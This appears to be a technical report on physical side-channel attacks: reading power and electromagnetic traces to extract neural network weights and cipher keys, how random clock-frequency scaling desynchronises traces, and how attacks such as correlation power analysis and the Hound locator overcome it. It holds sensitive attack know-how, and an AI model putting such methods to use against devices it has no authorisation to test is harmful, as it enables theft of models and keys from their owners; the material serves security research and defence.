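# Locating neural network layers in desynchronised power and electromagnetic traces, and what frequency scaling does to model extraction

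## What power and electromagnetic traces reveal about a running neural network

A side-channel attack recovers secret information from a physical by-product of computation, such as the time it takes, the power it draws or the electromagnetic field it gives off. It needs no flaw in the software or the mathematics. Researchers developed the method in the 1990s to attack smart cards and similar devices that hold cipher keys. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) surveys work, begun in 2018, that applies the same techniques to chips running neural networks, where the secret is the network itself. Cipher designers have long had defences against such attacks, some of which make the chip's timing irregular, for instance by changing its clock frequency at random. Whether such a defence could protect a neural network depends on what information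 the signals carry and how an attacker reads them.

### Why power draw depends on the computation

A digital chip consists of transistors that act as switches. When a switch changes state, charge flows, which consumes power and produces electromagnetic radiation. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) describes two ways this activity reveals the computation. First, different operations use different circuits, so an addition may draw more or less power than loading a value from memory. Second, the number of transistors that switch within a circuit depends on the data, so adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may switch more of them than adding 01 and 00.

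Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the usual formula for the power that switching consumes:

$$P_{\text{dynamic}} = \alpha \, C \, V^2 f$$

Here α is the fraction of the time the transistors are switching, C is the capacitance they charge, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Operations and data both affect the signal by changing α. Changing the clock frequency alters the height of the signal as well as its timing.

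A trace is a recording over time of a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emission while it computes. Experimenters typically measure power through the voltage across a small resistor in the supply line, and emission with a probe near the chip. Only some of the recording is useful. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) write the total as the sum of a part that depends on the data, a part that depends on the operation, a constant, and noise.

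The data-dependent part is small. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces of a smart card encrypting random messages with AES, the standard block cipher, and sorted them by the lowest bit of one intermediate byte. At the moment when the card computed that byte, the measurements averaged 116.9 on a scale from 0 to 255 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a standard deviation of about 10 in each group. The two distributions overlap too much for a single measurement to reveal the bit, but averages over many traces separate them reliably.

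### What a network computes

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer contains units, called neurons, that all do the same kind of arithmetic. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs $x_i$ by a stored number $w_i$, its weight, adds up the products together with a further stored number $b$, its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to the result:

$$o = \phi\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

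The function φ is the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional layer, widely used in image recognition, slides a small grid of weights across the image and repeats the same weighted sum at each position.

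Hardware rarely computes such a sum in one go. It performs a chain of multiply-and-accumulate steps, each of which adds one product to a running total:

$$z_i = z_{i-1} + w_i x_i$$

The processor usually keeps the running total, or partial sum, in a small internal store called a register and overwrites it at each step. These partial sums are important later in this report because each depends on only a few unknown weights.

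A network's architecture is the type, order and size of its layers, along with their connections and activation functions. Its weights are the numbers that training sets within those layers, including, in this report, the biases. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can do different jobs. Recovering the architecture from traces is called architecture extraction, and recovering the weights is called weight extraction.

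Architecture shows mostly in the operation-dependent part of the signal, since a large convolution keeps the chip busy for longer, and in a different pattern, than a small fully connected layer does. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) reports a strong correlation between the magnetic signal of a graphics processor and the steps of the network running on it. Weights show mostly in the data-dependent part, which is far fainter. The division is not strict, however. On some microcontrollers, the duration of a multiplication varies with the numbers multiplied, so timing alone can leak weights. *Guess My Weight* (2026), summarising earlier attacks, notes that timing can also reveal which activation function a layer uses, and that power or emission can disclose the network's inputs.

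### Three ways of reading traces

Simple power analysis, the most basic approach, needs only one trace or a handful. An attacker looks for visible patterns, by eye or with shape-recognition software, and matches them to known operations. Kocher and colleagues show a smart-card trace in which the ten rounds of an AES encryption stand out. In another example, from an RSA decryption, squarings appear as low bumps and multiplications as high ones. The card multiplies only where a key bit is 1, so an attacker can read the key from the trace. In a neural network's trace, repeated blocks may likewise mark out layers. The method fails where the informative variation is smaller than the noise, as it usually is for weights.

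In a template attack, the attacker first obtains a device of the same kind as the target, runs known computations on it, and builds a statistical description, called a template, of the trace that each computation or data value produces. The attacker then matches a trace from the target to the template that fits it best. According to Kocher and colleagues, the method makes theoretically optimal use of a few traces from the target, but may require a lot of work beforehand. The templates help only to the extent that the two devices leak information in the same way.

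Correlation power analysis (CPA) takes a large number of traces and tests guesses against them. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, developed it for ciphers, and it is the standard tool for attacks on weights. It works as follows:

1. The attacker runs the device on many different known inputs and records a trace for each.
2. For every candidate value of one secret number, say one weight, the attacker computes the intermediate result that the chip would have produced on each input.
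3. A leakage model turns each of these results into a predicted power draw.
4. The attacker correlates the predictions with the measurements and keeps the candidate that fits best.

The measure of fit is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For predictions $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and measurements $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with means $\bar h$ and $\bar p$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

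The correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and is unaffected by scale or offset, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many milliwatts a bit consumes.

A leakage model is an assumed rule that links the values a chip handles to its power draw. Two common ones are the Hamming weight model, which counts the bits set to 1 in a value, and the Hamming distance model, which counts the bits that flip when one value replaces another. The Hamming distance between two values is the Hamming weight of their exclusive-or. According to *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), the Hamming weight model usually suits a value travelling over a bus, and the Hamming distance model usually suits a register that receives a new value. Brier and colleagues treat the Hamming weight model as a special case of the Hamming distance model in which the previous value was zero. Both models are crude.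 For example, they assume that a flip from 0 to 1 draws as much power as a flip from 1 to 0, which is not quite true of real circuits.

As a toy example, suppose a four-bit register holds the partial sum 3, or 0011 in binary, and the chip is about to add the product of an unknown weight and an input. The attacker supplies the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and measures power readings of 20, 21, 30 and 21 in arbitrary units. If the weight is 3, the input 1 changes the sum to 6, or 0110, which flips two bits. The input 3 changes it to 12, or 1100, which flips all four. The table lists the bit flips for three candidate weights.

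| Guessed weight | New sum for inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Bits flipped | Correlation with readings | Bits set | Correlation with readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0100, 0101, 0110, 0111 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | −0.09 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0101, 0111, 1001, 1011 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0.49 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | −0.49 |
| 3 | 0110, 1001, 1100, 1111 | 2, 2, 4, 2 | 0.99 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | −0.28 |

With the bits-flipped model, the guess of 3 has by far the strongest correlation with the readings. With the bits-set model, the strongest correlation is for 2, if the attacker ignores the sign. The answer therefore depends on the leakage model. Four readings are also far too few in practice, because some wrong candidate would fit the noisy data by chance.

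How much a wrong guess lowers the correlation depends on the operation that uses the secret. Brier and colleagues show that when the operation is exclusive-or, a guess that is wrong in $k$ of $m$ bits multiplies the correlation by $(m-2k)/m$, so one wrong bit in a byte reduces it by a quarter. When the operation is multiplication by a secret weight, the number of wrong bits does not determine the reduction in this way.

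CPA also requires the chip to be performing the same operation at the same instant in every trace, because the attacker compares the traces instant by instant. Brier and colleagues state that their model assumes no desynchronising effects.

### Hiding and masking

Hiding, one of two broad classes of defence against power analysis, leaves the computed values unchanged but weakens their link to the trace by adding noise or varying the timing. Mooney (2025), in the university lecture *Hiding Countermeasures in Cryptographic Hardware*, states that no exploitable relationship remains if the chip consumes either a random or a constant amount of energy in every clock cycle. Real designs only approach this. Some alter the signal's amplitude with noise generators, power filters or specially balanced logic, while others alter its timing by inserting dummy operations, shuffling the order of steps or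 randomly changing the clock frequency.

Timing variation hinders an attacker less than amplitude noise does, measured by the number of traces the attack needs. Kocher and colleagues estimate that amplitude noise which cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor $k$ multiplies that number by $k^2$, whereas making the moment of the sensitive operation $k$ times harder to predict increases it only in proportion to $k$. Both estimates hold only for disturbance that the attacker cannot remove with signal processing.

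Masking splits each secret-dependent value into random parts, called shares, which the chip processes separately. To mask the value 1001, for instance, the chip might draw the random number 0110 and store it alongside 1111, the exclusive-or of the two. Either share alone is random and reveals nothing about the value. According to the textbook chapter *Masking* (2007), the method's main attraction is that it works even on a device whose power draw depends on its data. An attacker can still combine measurements taken while the chip handles the different shares, but Kocher and colleagues report that in noisy conditions the number of traces needed can grow exponentially with the number of shares. Brier and colleagues thought that adding desynchronisation would easily thwart such attacks, and they recommended combining defences because none was secure alone.

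### The devices, the attacker and the motive

Published attacks target four kinds of hardware. A microcontroller is a cheap computer on a single chip that carries out instructions largely one after another, so its traces are the easiest to interpret. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure, often to run many multiply-and-accumulate units in parallel. Edge accelerators are circuits designed to run neural networks in products such as cameras and drones, and they also use arrays of these units. Graphics processors (GPUs) run a very large number of threads at once.

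Parallel hardware makes individual units harder to measure, because a trace of the whole chip combines the power of every unit. In an idealised simulation, Brosch and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio for one unit approached zero once more than 16 units ran together, even with no measurement noise. CPA can still succeed at low ratios, but this effect pushes attackers towards probes that pick up emission from one small part of the chip. Horvath and colleagues point out that thread scheduling on GPUs can also vary in time, so the traces become misaligned even without a deliberate defence.

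Because these chips end up in devices that attackers can own or hold, the usual threat model assumes that the attacker can feed the device inputs and measure its power draw or emission while it runs the trained network. It excludes injecting faults and reading the weights directly out of memory. A black-box attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights, while a grey-box attacker already knows part of the model. Most attacks on weights are grey-box. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the exact architecture, because architectures are often public or easy to infer. Physical possession is not always necessary, since some processors report their own power consumption to software, though Qaiss and colleagues doubt that such readings are fine enough to recover weights.

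Owners care because copying a trained network costs much less than making one. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists the data collection, engineering and training costs that a thief avoids. A competitor who wants the product needs only a network that performs as well, not the exact weights. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) measures success in that case by accuracy, which is performance on the task. It distinguishes accuracy from fidelity, which is agreement with the original's predictions, including its mistakes. Recovering a network that performs like the original without matching every weight is called approximate extraction.

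A copy also helps an attacker make the original network give wrong answers. The attacker can do this with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause errors, such as an altered image that a camera misclassifies. These are much easier to find when the attacker can inspect the network's internals, and an example that fools one network often fools a similar one. An attacker with a good copy can therefore search for adversarial examples on the copy and try only the finished result on the real device.

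## How a changing clock desynchronises traces

Desynchronisation makes the attacked operation fall on different samples in different traces, which breaks the alignment that correlation power analysis (CPA) relies on. A chip works in clock cycles, and a cycle at frequency $f$ lasts $1/f$ seconds. If the attacked operation takes place in cycle $n$, and cycle $i$ runs at frequency $f_i$, the operation appears in the recording at time

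$$t = t_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{f_i}$$

where $t_0$ is the gap between the start of the recording and the start of the computation. An oscilloscope that takes $s$ samples a second stores the operation at sample $s \times t$. With a steady clock, a fixed program and a reliable starting signal, that number is the same every time. The forms of desynchronisation differ in which part of the formula they disturb.

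### Forms of desynchronisation

A constant shift changes $t_0$, as when the attacker starts one recording slightly later than another. Everything in the trace moves by the same amount, so the attacker can slide one trace along the other until the two match. Coron and Kizhvatov (2009), in *An Efficient Method for Random Delay Generation in Embedded Software*, assume that an attacker could undo even large delays this way if those delays came only at the start and end of an encryption.

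Random delays change $n$. The program runs loops of dummy instructions at several points, and the sum of the delays before the attacked operation determines how far it shifts. Coron and Kizhvatov prefer many short delays to a few long ones, which are easier to spot and cut out. But variations in independent delays partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum of $N$ delays grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, while the time they add grows as $N$. Their Floating Mean method picks a new average delay for each run and draws that run's delays around it. The delays in a run then tend to be long or short together, so the standard deviation of their sum grows almost in proportion to $N$.

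Clock jitter makes individual cycles slightly longer or shorter than their nominal length. Some jitter comes from manufacturing variation, and a designer can add more. A phase shift moves the clock's ticks by a fraction of a cycle without changing its frequency. *An EDA-Friendly Protection Scheme Against Side-Channel Attacks* (2013) describes a circuit that makes several copies of one clock, each slightly later than the last, and switches between them from cycle to cycle.

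If the clock stays steady, voltage changes affect the height of the signal but not the timing of the operation. Switching power depends on the square of the voltage, so going from 0.75 to 1.05 volts nearly doubles the power. Voltage changes are listed here because chips commonly scale voltage and frequency together, and designers have randomised both.

Frequency changes alter the $f_i$ by large amounts and can move an operation much further than jitter does. At 25 MHz, cycle 1,000 falls 40 microseconds after the start of the computation, and at 75 MHz it falls 13.3 microseconds after the start. On an oscilloscope taking 250 million samples a second, these are samples 10,000 and 3,333. If the clock runs at 25 MHz for the first 500 cycles and at 75 MHz for the rest, cycle 1,000 falls at sample 6,667.

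A change of frequency also stretches or compresses the traces, so sliding them cannot correct the misalignment. One cycle covers 10 samples at 25 MHz and 3.3 samples at 75 MHz. If an attacker lines up a 25 MHz trace and a 75 MHz trace at cycle 1,000, the traces are 667 samples apart by cycle 1,100.

Much of the research on desynchronised traces has used far milder distortion than a changing clock produces. ASCAD, a public set of traces widely used to test attacks, contains shifts of at most 100 samples, which its makers added in software after recording at one fixed frequency. In *A Deep Learning-Assisted Template Attack Against Dynamic Frequency Scaling Countermeasures*, Galli, Lattari and colleagues (2024) recorded a chip whose clock frequency changed and measured an average desynchronisation of 64,536 samples. They warn that an attack that succeeds on artificial shifts may behave differently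 on such traces.

### Why misalignment weakens correlation power analysis

Suppose the attacked operation falls on the sample under test in only a fraction $q$ of the traces. In the rest, that sample records activity unrelated to the attacker's predictions. The covariance between predictions and measurements then shrinks to about $q$ times its value in aligned traces, while the variance of the measurements stays roughly the same, so the correlation falls from $\rho$ to about $q\rho$.

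Coron and Kizhvatov, in *Analysis and Improvement of the Random Delay Countermeasure of CHES 2009*, give the consequence for the number of traces $T$. When the correlation is below about 0.2, an attack needs roughly 3 divided by its square, so that

$$T \approx \frac{3}{(q\rho)^2}$$

An attack needs about 300 traces when they are aligned and the correlation is 0.1. If the operation lands on the best sample in only one trace out of ten, the correlation drops to 0.01 and the attack needs about 30,000 traces.

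The attacker can choose which sample to test, so $q$ is the probability of the most likely position. A wider spread of positions does not necessarily lower $q$. Coron and Kizhvatov compare a delay that is equally likely to take any value in a range with one that takes only the two extreme values. Over 100 positions, the two-value delay has the larger standard deviation, about 50 positions against 29. But its $q$ is one half, so the attacker needs only 4 times as many traces, compared with 10,000 times as many for the uniform delay.

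They found this problem in their own earlier work. With the settings they had used in practice, Floating Mean bunched the total delay around 16 peaks instead of spreading it evenly. Breaking it had taken 45,000 traces, 18 times the 2,500 needed for plain independent delays. A forecast based on the standard deviation gives 28 times, and one based on the peak probability gives 13. The peak probability is therefore a rough guide, though its forecast is closer than the standard deviation's.

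An attacker can recover part of the loss by summing neighbouring samples. A sum over $r$ samples includes the operation if it falls on any of them, which can raise $q$ by a factor of up to $r$. The sum also includes the noise of all $r$ samples, which divides the correlation by $\sqrt{r}$ if only one of them carries the signal. The correlation therefore rises by a factor of up to $\sqrt{r}$, and the number of traces needed falls by a factor of up to $r$. This agrees with earlier research reported in Coron and Kizhvatov's 2009 paper, in which the number of traces grows with the square of the displacement without summing but only linearly with summing. The linear case matches Kocher and colleagues' estimate for timing variation.

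### A test of each kind of variation

Galli, Guarisco and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Run-Time Variability on Side-Channel Attacks Targeting FPGAs*, varied voltage, phase and frequency separately. They built a small processor on an Artix-7 FPGA and ran an unprotected software version of the AES cipher on it. A random number generator supplied new clock or voltage values, and each change began as soon as the last had taken effect. A frequency change took tens of microseconds, so several occurred within each encryption. Two clock generators alternated, one driving the processor while the other was being set to its next frequency, so the processor never had to pause.

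The attacks targeted the first-round S-box, a lookup table that AES applies to each byte. The researchers tried CPA with up to 100,000 traces and a template attack. They repeated both after high-pass filtering the traces, which removes slow changes, and after averaging groups of 100 or 1,000 consecutive samples. The table gives the CPA results; "failed" means 100,000 traces did not yield all 16 bytes of the key.

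| What varied | Values | Correlation, raw traces | Traces needed, raw | Fewest traces needed after processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 MHz, 1 V | 0.419 | 200 | 200 |
| Voltage | 0.99–1.01 V | 0.428 | 200 | 200 |
| Voltage | 0.75–1.05 V | 0.102 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Phase | 0–30 degrees | 0.191 | 200 | 200 |
| Frequency | 38.375–39.5 MHz | 0.046 | failed | 5,000 |
| Frequency | 30–65 MHz | 0.033 | failed | failed |
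| Frequency | 25–75 MHz, 6 frequencies | 0.040 | failed | failed |
| Frequency | 25–75 MHz, 401 frequencies | 0.035 | failed | failed |

Most of the disturbance from varying the voltage widely came from slow swings that the voltage regulator added to the signal. When the researchers filtered out these swings, the correlation rose from 0.102 to 0.335, so the variation was less effective than it first looked. Phase shifts had little effect. At 50 MHz, a 30-degree shift is a twelfth of a cycle, or 1.7 nanoseconds, which is less than half the gap between two samples. The result gives little evidence about designs that jump between phases up to a whole cycle apart.

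The researchers also trained the template attack on one Artix-7 chip and used it on another. It still worked, so natural differences between chips of this family offered no protection.

In the narrow frequency range, which imitates clock jitter, averaging 100 samples raised the correlation from 0.046 to 0.215, probably because the operation moved little between traces. Between 38.375 and 39.5 MHz, the position of cycle 1,000 can vary by at most 186 samples, so a window of 100 or 1,000 samples catches the operation in many or all of the traces. Between 25 and 75 MHz, the position can vary by 6,667 samples, far more than either window. Averaging also helped the attacker more than the simple theory predicts. Even with a steady clock, averaging 100 samples raised the correlation from 0.419 to 0.587, which implies that several neighbouring samples carried the signal.

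The inverse-square rule fits the narrow range poorly. A drop in correlation from 0.419 to 0.046 should have raised the number of traces needed from 200 to about 17,000, but CPA on the raw traces failed with 100,000.

Galli and colleagues conclude that protection depends on how far apart the frequencies are and hardly at all on how many there are. The evidence for the first claim is good, since attacks succeeded against a 3% range but failed against ranges spanning a factor of two or three. The second claim rests on one comparison, between 6 and 401 frequencies over the same range. Both versions defeated every attack, so only the correlations could have shown a difference in strength, and they were nearly equal.

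Six frequencies were enough, presumably because the clock changed frequency during the encryption, at moments unrelated to its start, which created many more possible positions for the attacked operation. If the clock had picked one of the six frequencies and held it until that operation, there would have been only six possible positions. With $q$ at one sixth, the attack would then have needed only about 7,200 traces instead of 200.

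### Random clocks for ciphers, and attacks on them

Yang and colleagues first proposed random scaling of voltage and frequency as a defence in 2005, according to Galli, Lattari and colleagues. The survey *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) describes an early objection. In simulated traces from such a chip, high spikes stood out, and their spacing revealed the sequence of clock frequencies.

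Designers responded mainly by making the clock less predictable. Brisfors, Moraitis and Dubrova trace this development on FPGAs in *Side-Channel Attack Countermeasures Based On Clock Randomization Have a Fundamental Flaw*. In 2008 Zafar and Har encrypted each block of data at a different frequency, and in 2010 they and Park suggested changing the frequency every clock cycle. In 2011 Güneysu and Moradi chose among phase-shifted copies of one clock. In 2019 Jayasinghe and colleagues published RFTC, which stored 1,024 clock settings with three frequencies each.

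RFTC's designers measured its strength by counting the different total times an encryption could take. Their AES circuit needed ten cycles, each at one of three frequencies. The total depends on how many cycles each frequency gets, not on their order, so each setting allows

$$\binom{10+3-1}{10} = 66$$

totals, and 1,024 settings allow 67,584. Hettwer and colleagues reached almost 20 million a year later in *Lightweight Side-Channel Protection using Dynamic Clock Randomization*.

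Such counts overstate the protection in two ways. First, they ignore how often each outcome occurs, as Landin and Jilborg (2023) point out in *Determining the Optimal Frequencies for a Duplicated Randomized Clock SCA Countermeasure*. By the dilution argument, the most common outcome is the one that matters. Second, they describe the end of the encryption, but an attacker may target the beginning. Timing uncertainty builds up from cycle to cycle, and little has built up by the end of the first round. Brisfors and colleagues calculate that there are 3,072 possible times at that point instead of 67,584, and 2,056 instead of 20 million.

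They then attacked their own random clock, which switched among four frequencies between 7.7 and 12.7 MHz. CPA needed 400 traces without this defence, but failed even with 10 million when the defence was on and each clock cycle had only a few samples. Denser sampling revealed the power peak at each clock tick, and the researchers used these peaks to align the traces. CPA then succeeded with as few as 3,000 traces, and a neural network trained to attack the first round needed 319 to 582. Their equipment could not sample a chip densely enough at normal speed, so they slowed the clock tenfold for the test. They assume that a real attacker would use a faster oscilloscope.

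Landin and Jilborg used the same kind of board to look for better frequencies. CPA recovered the key with 3,750 traces for the set of frequencies that Brisfors and colleagues had used, and with up to 6,000 for the other sets. A set spanning 3.7 to 14.4 MHz, a fourfold range, raised the number only to 5,500.

Landin and Jilborg used a different target and attack from Galli, Guarisco and colleagues, whose test seems to contradict theirs because a threefold frequency range withstood 100,000 traces. Landin and Jilborg attacked a dedicated AES circuit in which each round produces a peak, and they aligned the traces by those peaks before running CPA. Galli, Guarisco and colleagues attacked software running on a processor, recorded between 3 and 10 samples per cycle across the widest range, and did not try to reconstruct the clock. Their result shows that a wide range defeats filtering and averaging,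 but not whether it defeats an attacker who can work out the frequency at each moment.

*An FPGA-Based Open-Source Hardware-Software Framework for Side-Channel Security Research* (Zoni, Galimberti and Galli, 2024) reports a second test on the same kind of processor, using a stronger attack. CPA recovered the key from unprotected AES with 180 traces, a neural network with 10 and templates with 3. Once the clock was randomised, CPA failed with up to a million traces, templates never succeeded, and the neural network succeeded in 6% of attempts. Templates also failed against the ciphers Camellia, Clefia and Seed under the same defence.

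Galli, Lattari and colleagues realigned desynchronised traces by reconstructing the clock. They trained a neural network to recognise which frequency the chip was using in each part of a trace, then stretched or compressed each part to match a single reference clock. An ordinary template attack on the corrected traces ranked the right key first. The method requires training on a copy of the target device, with a record of its clock frequency at every moment.

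### The lack of a security proof

Designers can prove that a masking scheme resists a defined class of attacks. Galli, Guarisco and colleagues acknowledge that hiding defences, including random clocks, have no such proof. Their designers can report only that the attacks tried so far have failed, and an attack that aligns the traces better can still succeed. For example, Galli, Lattari and colleagues report that the 2021 random clock of Dao and colleagues used 219,000 frequencies and withstood CPA with 5 million traces, but that a neural network recovered 13 of the key's 16 bytes.

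A proof does not guarantee better protection in practice, though. Zoni and colleagues also tested a version of AES with software masking, and their neural network broke it in 98% of attempts, compared with 6% for the random clock. Hiding is also easy to implement on many low-cost chips, which can already change their clock frequency, but changing it over a wide range slows the chip and makes its running time harder to predict.

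In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Against Obfuscation*, Galli (2026) presents an attack, Owl, that recovers keys despite frequency scaling, and a new random-clock module, Rabbit, that strongly resisted the advanced attacks he tried. He rates frequency scaling the most robust of the hiding techniques he examined, but considers absolute security unrealistic.

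## Locating a cipher in a trace whose clock keeps changing

Most of the attacks described so far used traces that each held one encryption, starting at a known point. An attacker who records a device in ordinary use instead gets one long trace, with encryptions scattered among the processor's other operations. The attacker has to find them before trying to undo the effects of a changing clock.

### Locating, aligning and recovering

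Locating means finding where in a trace a given operation begins. Aligning means shifting or cutting traces so that the same operation falls at the same position in each. The last step is to recover the secret with CPA or another statistical attack.

Locating an encryption in a trace does not guarantee that an attack on it will succeed. Galli describes AES traces from a chip that switched at random among six frequencies between 35 and 60 MHz. Each trace contained exactly one encryption, so there was nothing to locate. Even so, the highest signal-to-noise ratio for the first S-box output was about 94 times lower than at a steady 45 MHz. Galli, Lattari and colleagues had to realign these traces by reconstructing the clock.

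Localizing leakage is a different problem from locating a cipher. In *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables*, Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues (2025) look for the samples at which a chip leaks its secret, so that designers can fix the responsible code or circuit. Every sample in their traces has a fixed time relative to the start of the encryption, so someone has already located the encryption.

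That first step can take a lot of work even on an undefended device. In *Semi-Automatic Locating of Cryptographic Operations in Side-Channel Traces*, Trautmann, Beckers and colleagues (2022) recorded a trace of a call to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to encrypt a single block of data. The AES encryption took up 0.00028% of the trace, and the rest was overhead.

Laboratories avoid having to locate the cipher by using a trigger signal. The program under test raises the voltage on an output pin just before it encrypts, and the oscilloscope uses that signal to mark the start. Commercial products rarely offer such a signal. Galli points out that most public datasets are already cut into one encryption per trace, so researchers who use them never face the problem.

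Using a trigger hides part of the protection that a random clock might give, because it resets the timing uncertainty to zero at each encryption. Without a trigger, the uncertainty builds up from the start of the recording. A test that uses a trigger therefore measures only how well the defence hinders alignment and recovery.

Secure boot is a realistic case without a trigger. When the device starts, it checks the signature on its encrypted firmware and then decrypts the firmware block by block. An attacker cannot feed in chosen data, because the signature check would fail and the device would stop. In a test program that followed this sequence, Trautmann and colleagues had to find 500 AES decryptions in a trace of 250 million samples. They also had to match each decryption to its block of encrypted data, which is the input to the CPA predictions, and missing one would have shifted every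 later match.

### Locators that assume a regular signal

The simplest way to locate an operation is to record what it looks like and search for that shape. Barenghi, Falcetti and Pelosi (2022), in *Locating Side Channel Leakage in Time through Matched Filters*, did this with a standard technique from radio communications. The attacker records the encryption on a device of the same model as the target, which gives a template $h$ of $N$ samples, and slides it along the trace $x$. Apart from a fixed delay, the filter's output at sample $n$ is

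$$y(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} h(k)\,x(n+k)$$

The output peaks where the trace resembles the template. A template still works when the key and the input change because the data-dependent part of the signal is small. On a microcontroller with a steady 32 MHz clock, a template averaged from 1,000 recordings found all 5,000 AES encryptions in the test traces at three of the four detection thresholds tried.

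A matched filter assumes that the encryption has the same shape every time, but a changing clock stretches and compresses it.

Trautmann and colleagues did without a second device. Their method uses the fact that ciphers repeat nearly identical rounds, of which AES with a 128-bit key has nine. If a round takes $m$ clock cycles, the clock frequency is $f$ and the oscilloscope takes $s$ samples a second, the round covers

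$$w = \frac{s}{f}\,m$$

samples. At each position in the trace, the program cuts out nine consecutive pieces of width $w$ and measures how similar they are. The best position supplies a template, which the program then uses to find the other encryptions. The analyst needs to know how many encryptions the trace contains and roughly how long a round lasts. In the secure-boot test, the analysis took about two hours and a few minutes of human checking, after which CPA recovered the key.

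This method assumes that $w$ is constant, but tripling the clock frequency cuts it to a third. Even the much smaller drift of a microcontroller's own oscillator reduced the share of operations found to 82%, from 100% with a stable external clock, though refining the template restored it to 100%. The researchers state that the method does not work against effective random delays or an unstable clock. Masking does not affect the method, since it leaves the sequence of rounds intact.

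In *A Deep-Learning Technique to Locate Cryptographic Operations in Side-Channel Traces*, Chiari, Galli and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed template with a neural network trained to recognise the start of an encryption in its many distorted forms. Their processor inserted a random number of extra instructions, with a maximum of two or four, between consecutive program instructions. The network classified short windows of the trace by whether they contained the start of an encryption. It located all 512 executions of each of five cipher programs, including a masked version of AES, while the matched filter and the semi-automatic method found none of the AES encryptions.

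CPA then recovered the AES key using 1,125 to 3,695 encryptions. The higher numbers came from traces in which other programs ran between the encryptions. Doubling the maximum delay made little difference.

The network needed training examples with known starting points, so Chiari and colleagues ran encryptions on a copy of the target device and put a series of idle instructions before each one to mark its start. At a steady 50 MHz, the idle stretch stood out in the trace. When the clock changes at random, the power draw does too, and Galli notes that idle instructions then become indistinguishable from the encryption.

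### How Hound works

Filtering and averaging failed against a wide frequency range in the test by Galli, Guarisco and colleagues. *Hound* (Galli, Chiari and Zoni, 2024) showed that such a range does not hide where an encryption starts. Hound has the same overall design as the random-delay locator, with changes to the training and the clean-up of the results.

The attacker first records traces on a copy of the target device with the random clock running. Some traces contain one encryption each, and others contain only unrelated programs. Software cuts the traces into windows about as long as one cipher round and labels each window as the start of an encryption, the rest of an encryption, or other activity (noise). The separate label for the start lets the attacker distinguish two encryptions that run back to back. A convolutional network then learns to assign these labels. It averages the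 features it detects over the whole window, so a pattern affects the result wherever in the window it occurs.

To search a new trace, the attacker slides a window along it and has the network label each position. Some labels are wrong, so a clean-up step replaces each one with the most common label among its neighbours. An encryption begins wherever the cleaned label changes to "start". Heavy smoothing can also erase real encryptions, so the program repeats the clean-up with lighter smoothing in any gap long enough to hold another one. Finally, it cuts the trace at the detected starting points.

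The pieces Hound cuts out of a trace begin at about the same point in the cipher. Hound does not work out the clock frequency or correct the stretching within an encryption, so later operations still fall at different positions in different pieces.

### What the Hound test measured

The simplest measure of a locator is its hit rate, the share of real encryptions that it finds. Researchers differ on how accurate a location must be to count as a hit. Trautmann and colleagues counted a hit if the located segment overlapped the real encryption by at least one round, so a locator can have a 100% hit rate and still make considerable errors in position.

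Intersection over union (IoU) measures that error. If $A$ is the stretch of trace that the encryption really occupies and $B$ is the stretch that the locator marks, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where the bars denote length. Suppose an encryption runs from sample 1,000 to sample 11,000 and the locator marks samples 500 to 11,000. The two stretches share 10,000 samples and together cover 10,500, so the IoU is 95.2%.

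Hound's 2024 version found only starting points. Galli, Chiari and Zoni calculated the IoU by assuming the end point was correct, so their figures reflect only errors at the start.

The test used a RISC-V processor built on an FPGA. The clock switched at random among 760 frequencies between 5 and 100 MHz, about 41 times during each AES encryption. At 125 million samples a second, a clock cycle covered 25 samples at the lowest frequency and 1.25 at the highest. The targets were AES, Clefia, Camellia and a masked version of AES. Each ran both back to back and with other programs between encryptions.

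Hound found every encryption in every case, and Galli reports no false alarms. The mean IoU ranged from 91.9% to 98.5%. Because only the start could be wrong, an IoU of 98.5% means an error of about 1.5% of the encryption's length, and 91.9% means an error of 8 or 9%. In ten-round AES, an error of 8% would be most of a round. That is accurate enough to cut out the encryption but far too coarse for CPA on single samples, so the traces would need further alignment first.

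The researchers also recovered the AES key, using 74 encryptions when these ran back to back and 571 when other programs ran in between. Hound found every encryption in both cases, but it may have located their starting points less accurately when other programs ran in between, which could explain the difference.

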